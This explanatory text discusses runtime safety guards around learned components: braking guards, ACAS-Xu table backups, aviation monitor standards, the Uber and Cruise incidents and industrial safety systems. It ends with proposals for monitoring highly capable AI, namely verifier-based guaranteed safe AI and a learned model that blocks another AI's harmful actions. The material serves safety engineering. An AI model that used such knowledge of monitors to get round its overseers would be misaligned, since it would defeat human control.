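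A guard that checks the gap every tenth of a second has to act slightly earlier, because the network might accelerate the car between checks. At 3 m/s², the car would cover 2 metres before the next check and reach 20.3 m/s, and it would then need 44.5 metres to stop. The guard must therefore brake when the gap is 46.5 metres. An assessor can review this rule almost as easily as the landing-gear warning.

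The result depends on the assumed deceleration. On a wet road, braking might reach only 3 m/s², which raises d to 76.7 metres. A guard that can't distinguish wet roads from dry ones must always use the wet-road value, so on dry roads it brakes about 33 metres too early.

### Two chances to fail

A guard can also reduce the amount of testing a developer needs. Suppose the network makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, and the guard misses one such error in 100,000. If the two fail independently, the whole system fails once in a billion hours. The 3/T rule would then require 30,000 hours of testing for the network and 300,000 staged emergencies for the guard, instead of three billion hours for the whole system.

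Independence is a doubtful assumption, as the experiment with 27 versions of one program showed. In 2012 Bev Littlewood and John Rushby found a way to avoid it when one component is simple enough that it may have no design faults at all. The rate at which both fail together is then at most

(network's failure rate) × (probability that the guard has any fault).

If the network fails once in 10,000 hours and the assessor is 99.9% confident that the guard is faultless, the system fails at most once in ten million hours. This argument doesn't apply to a pair of networks, like those that read runway signs, because nobody would claim that either is faultless. It also covers only the guard's design, so a guard with perfect logic will still fail if its sensor reports a clear road when there is an obstacle.

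### A table behind the networks

The collision-avoidance networks described earlier imitate a lookup table, so the table makes an unusually good backup. Damour and colleagues used it this way in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021). They divided the possible encounters into boxes whose corners are entries in the table. For each box, a verifier tried to prove that the network's advice always matches the table's advice at one of the corners. If the verifier found no proof, they added the box and its table entries to a list. In flight, a small program uses the table if the current situation falls in a listed box and the network otherwise.

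In about 87% of the boxes, all corners have the same advice, and the network must give that advice. In the rest, the network may give the advice from any of the box's corners.

A fast verifier settled many of the boxes in about 15 minutes, and slower, exact ones spent 48 to 63 hours on the rest. But this covered only 304,000 boxes, because the team fixed both aircraft's speeds and assumed the aircraft were already at about the same height. With all five inputs free to vary, there would be about 36.8 billion boxes, or 121,000 times as many. Damour and colleagues say the fixed speeds are the worst case "most of the time", which is weaker than a proof.

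The aim was to save memory, and the backup uses very little. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that the two selected designs agreed with the table about 95% and 96% of the time and needed backups of only 162 and 39 kilobytes.

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, built their own version for two simplified, open-source collision-avoidance systems. They ran the networks on all of the roughly 39 million table entries instead of proving properties of boxes. In the best designs, the networks got at least 97% right, and a smaller correction table stores the right answers for the rest. The combined system therefore matches the original at every entry, however bad the network is, because a worse network only needs a larger correction table. The combined system takes up almost 1,000 times less space than the original table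 for horizontal advice and more than ten times less for vertical advice.

This guarantee covers only the table entries, and real encounters nearly always fall between them. The horizontal version also assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, and the tables for the full standard are up to 10,000 times larger. Damour's boxes cover the space between entries, but for a narrower set of encounters.

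Both designs can guarantee only that the system follows the table. Damour and colleagues treat the table as the requirement because it comes from an industry standard, and they add simulator tests to check the system's behavior over whole encounters. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* adapts the certification argument to the standard that EUROCAE and SAE are still writing. Neither design would work for a pedestrian detector, because nobody has a table of correct answers for it.

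### Guards in flight

In 2017 the standards body ASTM International published F3269, a standard for guarding complex functions in drones, and in 2021 it extended the standard to other aircraft. F3269 describes how to surround a complex function with a monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. The developer assures these parts to the level the hazard requires, and the complex function can then have a lower level of assurance.

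The guard with the best record overrides human pilots. American F-16 fighters have carried it since 2014. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a terrain map, and if the pilot is about to hit the ground, it rolls the aircraft upright and climbs. The US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. Its designers ranked avoiding the ground third, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way, so it acts only at the last moment.

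Tests with learned controllers are more recent. In 2020 Darren Cofer and colleagues at Collins Aerospace put a guard based on F3269 around a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera, and showed that the guard kept the aircraft safe even when the network was defective. In 2023 learned controllers flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. DARPA reported that the safety pilots on board never had to take over during the dogfights. These flights show that the arrangement is practical, but they were few and closely supervised, so they provide little evidence about rare failures.

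### What the guard can see

The F-16's guard needs only a map and the aircraft's own position and motion, but a car's guard needs information about what is on the road. Bloomfield and Rushby, in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, consider this the main difficulty. In 2024 they set out what they call the dependability perspective, which holds that engineers need a nearly complete understanding of any component they rely on for safety. Such an understanding is not feasible for a learned component, so engineers should rely on it as little as possible and surround it with layers of simpler guards. But a guard needs an accurate model of its surroundings, and in a self-driving car that model usually comes from a learned perception system whose accuracy nobody can assure. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers need both guards and better assurance of the learned parts.

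In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby still object to the growing focus on "safe AI" at the expense of "safe use of AI".

The problem is smaller if the guard's task is easier than the network's. The braking guard only has to detect whether something solid is within 46.5 metres, not whether it is a pedestrian. A laser scanner can often do that by measuring distances, without a network. Similarly, a runway cannot jump 50 metres sideways between two camera frames, so a simple program can reject a network's output if it shows such a jump.

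A monitor can also check the network's input. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and Daedalean, states that any performance guarantee requires the inputs in service to resemble those the developer planned for. A monitor can reject a foggy picture if the training images were all clear, but the network can still be wrong about a picture that looks ordinary.

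Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a more ambitious approach, predictive processing. The system uses its model of the surroundings to predict what the sensors will report next, then compares the prediction with the actual readings. A large difference suggests the model is wrong. This would probably catch a car that suddenly disappears from the model, but it might miss an obstacle that the sensors barely register.

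### False alarms

A guard that checks the road ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million reports an obstacle that isn't there, the car brakes hard about once every 28 hours of driving without needing to, and another car may run into it. The guard could wait for three reports in a row, which would remove most random errors. But the car would travel 4 metres further before braking, and a drifting plastic bag could look solid all three times.

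Developers are tempted to weaken a guard that interrupts too often. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber's software waited one second before emergency braking because the developers worried about false alarms. Uber had also turned off the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking so that the two systems would not interfere with each other.

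Frequent interruptions also mean that the developer gains little by adding a network, because the car performs like the simple backup when the guard is in control for much of the journey.

### When there is no safe fallback

A car can usually stop, although stopping in a motorway lane or on a railway crossing is dangerous. Even a sensible fallback can do harm when the system misclassifies the situation. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path. It stopped, wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and pulled over as its fallback required, dragging her about 20 feet.

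An aircraft cannot stop in the air. A guard on a landing system can command a climb and another landing attempt, but that requires enough fuel, working engines and somewhere to land. After a double engine failure, the recoverable set may be empty.

Some functions have no safe default. If a guard rejects a network's reading of a breast scan, calling the scan healthy could miss a cancer, and calling it cancerous could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. The guard would have to refer the scan to a radiologist, who may be no more accurate on it than the network.

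### Industrial plants

Factories and power plants are well suited to guards and have used them for decades. One system runs the process, and a separate safety system with its own sensors shuts it down when a measurement passes a limit. For example, a network could adjust a boiler's fuel to save money while a simple switch cuts the fuel at 80 bar. The guard can be this simple because the limit is known, a gauge can measure pressure without a learned model, and a boiler without fuel is usually safe.

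In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, from seven countries in all, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which gives advice on AI in such plants. The agencies wrote that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there, because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions by itself and can invent plausible but false information.

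The agencies are more open to other kinds of learned model. They note that some modern controllers already run small predictive models, for instance to detect anomalies. They advise plant owners to first consider whether an established method would do. Owners who use AI should set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control, and limit how far AI controls equipment without a human involved. The agencies also recommend exploring interpretable models where possible, and say that whether explanation tools are adequate for industrial plants is an open question.

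The advice is voluntary, and it relies on staff as a fallback, whereas a pressure switch does not depend on their skill or attention. The agencies themselves point out that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run the plant by hand, and that a problem can escalate before they notice it.

### Guards for general AI

Some researchers want to apply similar ideas to AI systems far more capable than today's industrial controllers. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has called for AI that combines well-understood parts under rigorous rules, where each part has a defined meaning that engineers can check. This extends the case for readable models to AI in general. The main obstacle is that nobody has built such a system that can handle nearly as wide a range of tasks as a large language model.

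Russell also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) with David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and others. The proposal allows the capable system to remain opaque and relies on three other parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how actions affect the world, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may instead bound the probability of harm. In the braking example, the world model is the formula for the stopping distance, and the specification is that the gap never reaches zero.

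Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. An opaque AI could propose a schedule for a power grid with a proof that no line will overload, and a small, certified program could check the proof, so operators would not have to trust the AI.

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that such proofs would apply only to the world model, not to the world itself. Nobody can write down exactly how a new molecule will act in a human body, or measure the body precisely enough to predict the result. Supporters reply that a world model can be cautious, allowing for many possibilities, and that the first uses would be in narrower areas such as power grids. But a very cautious model has the same drawback as a braking guard that assumes every road is wet, and it would block more actions as the range of actions grew. The proposal is therefore most convincing for the kinds of systems engineers already protect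 with guards.

The largest test of the idea was Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Yoshua Bengio, another co-author, founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop a different kind of guard, a learned model that takes no actions itself. It would estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action will cause harm, and block the action if the estimate is too high. Such a guard could cover far more situations than a formula can. But it would itself be a network that nobody can interpret, so an authority would face the same difficulty in certifying it as in certifying the system it protects.
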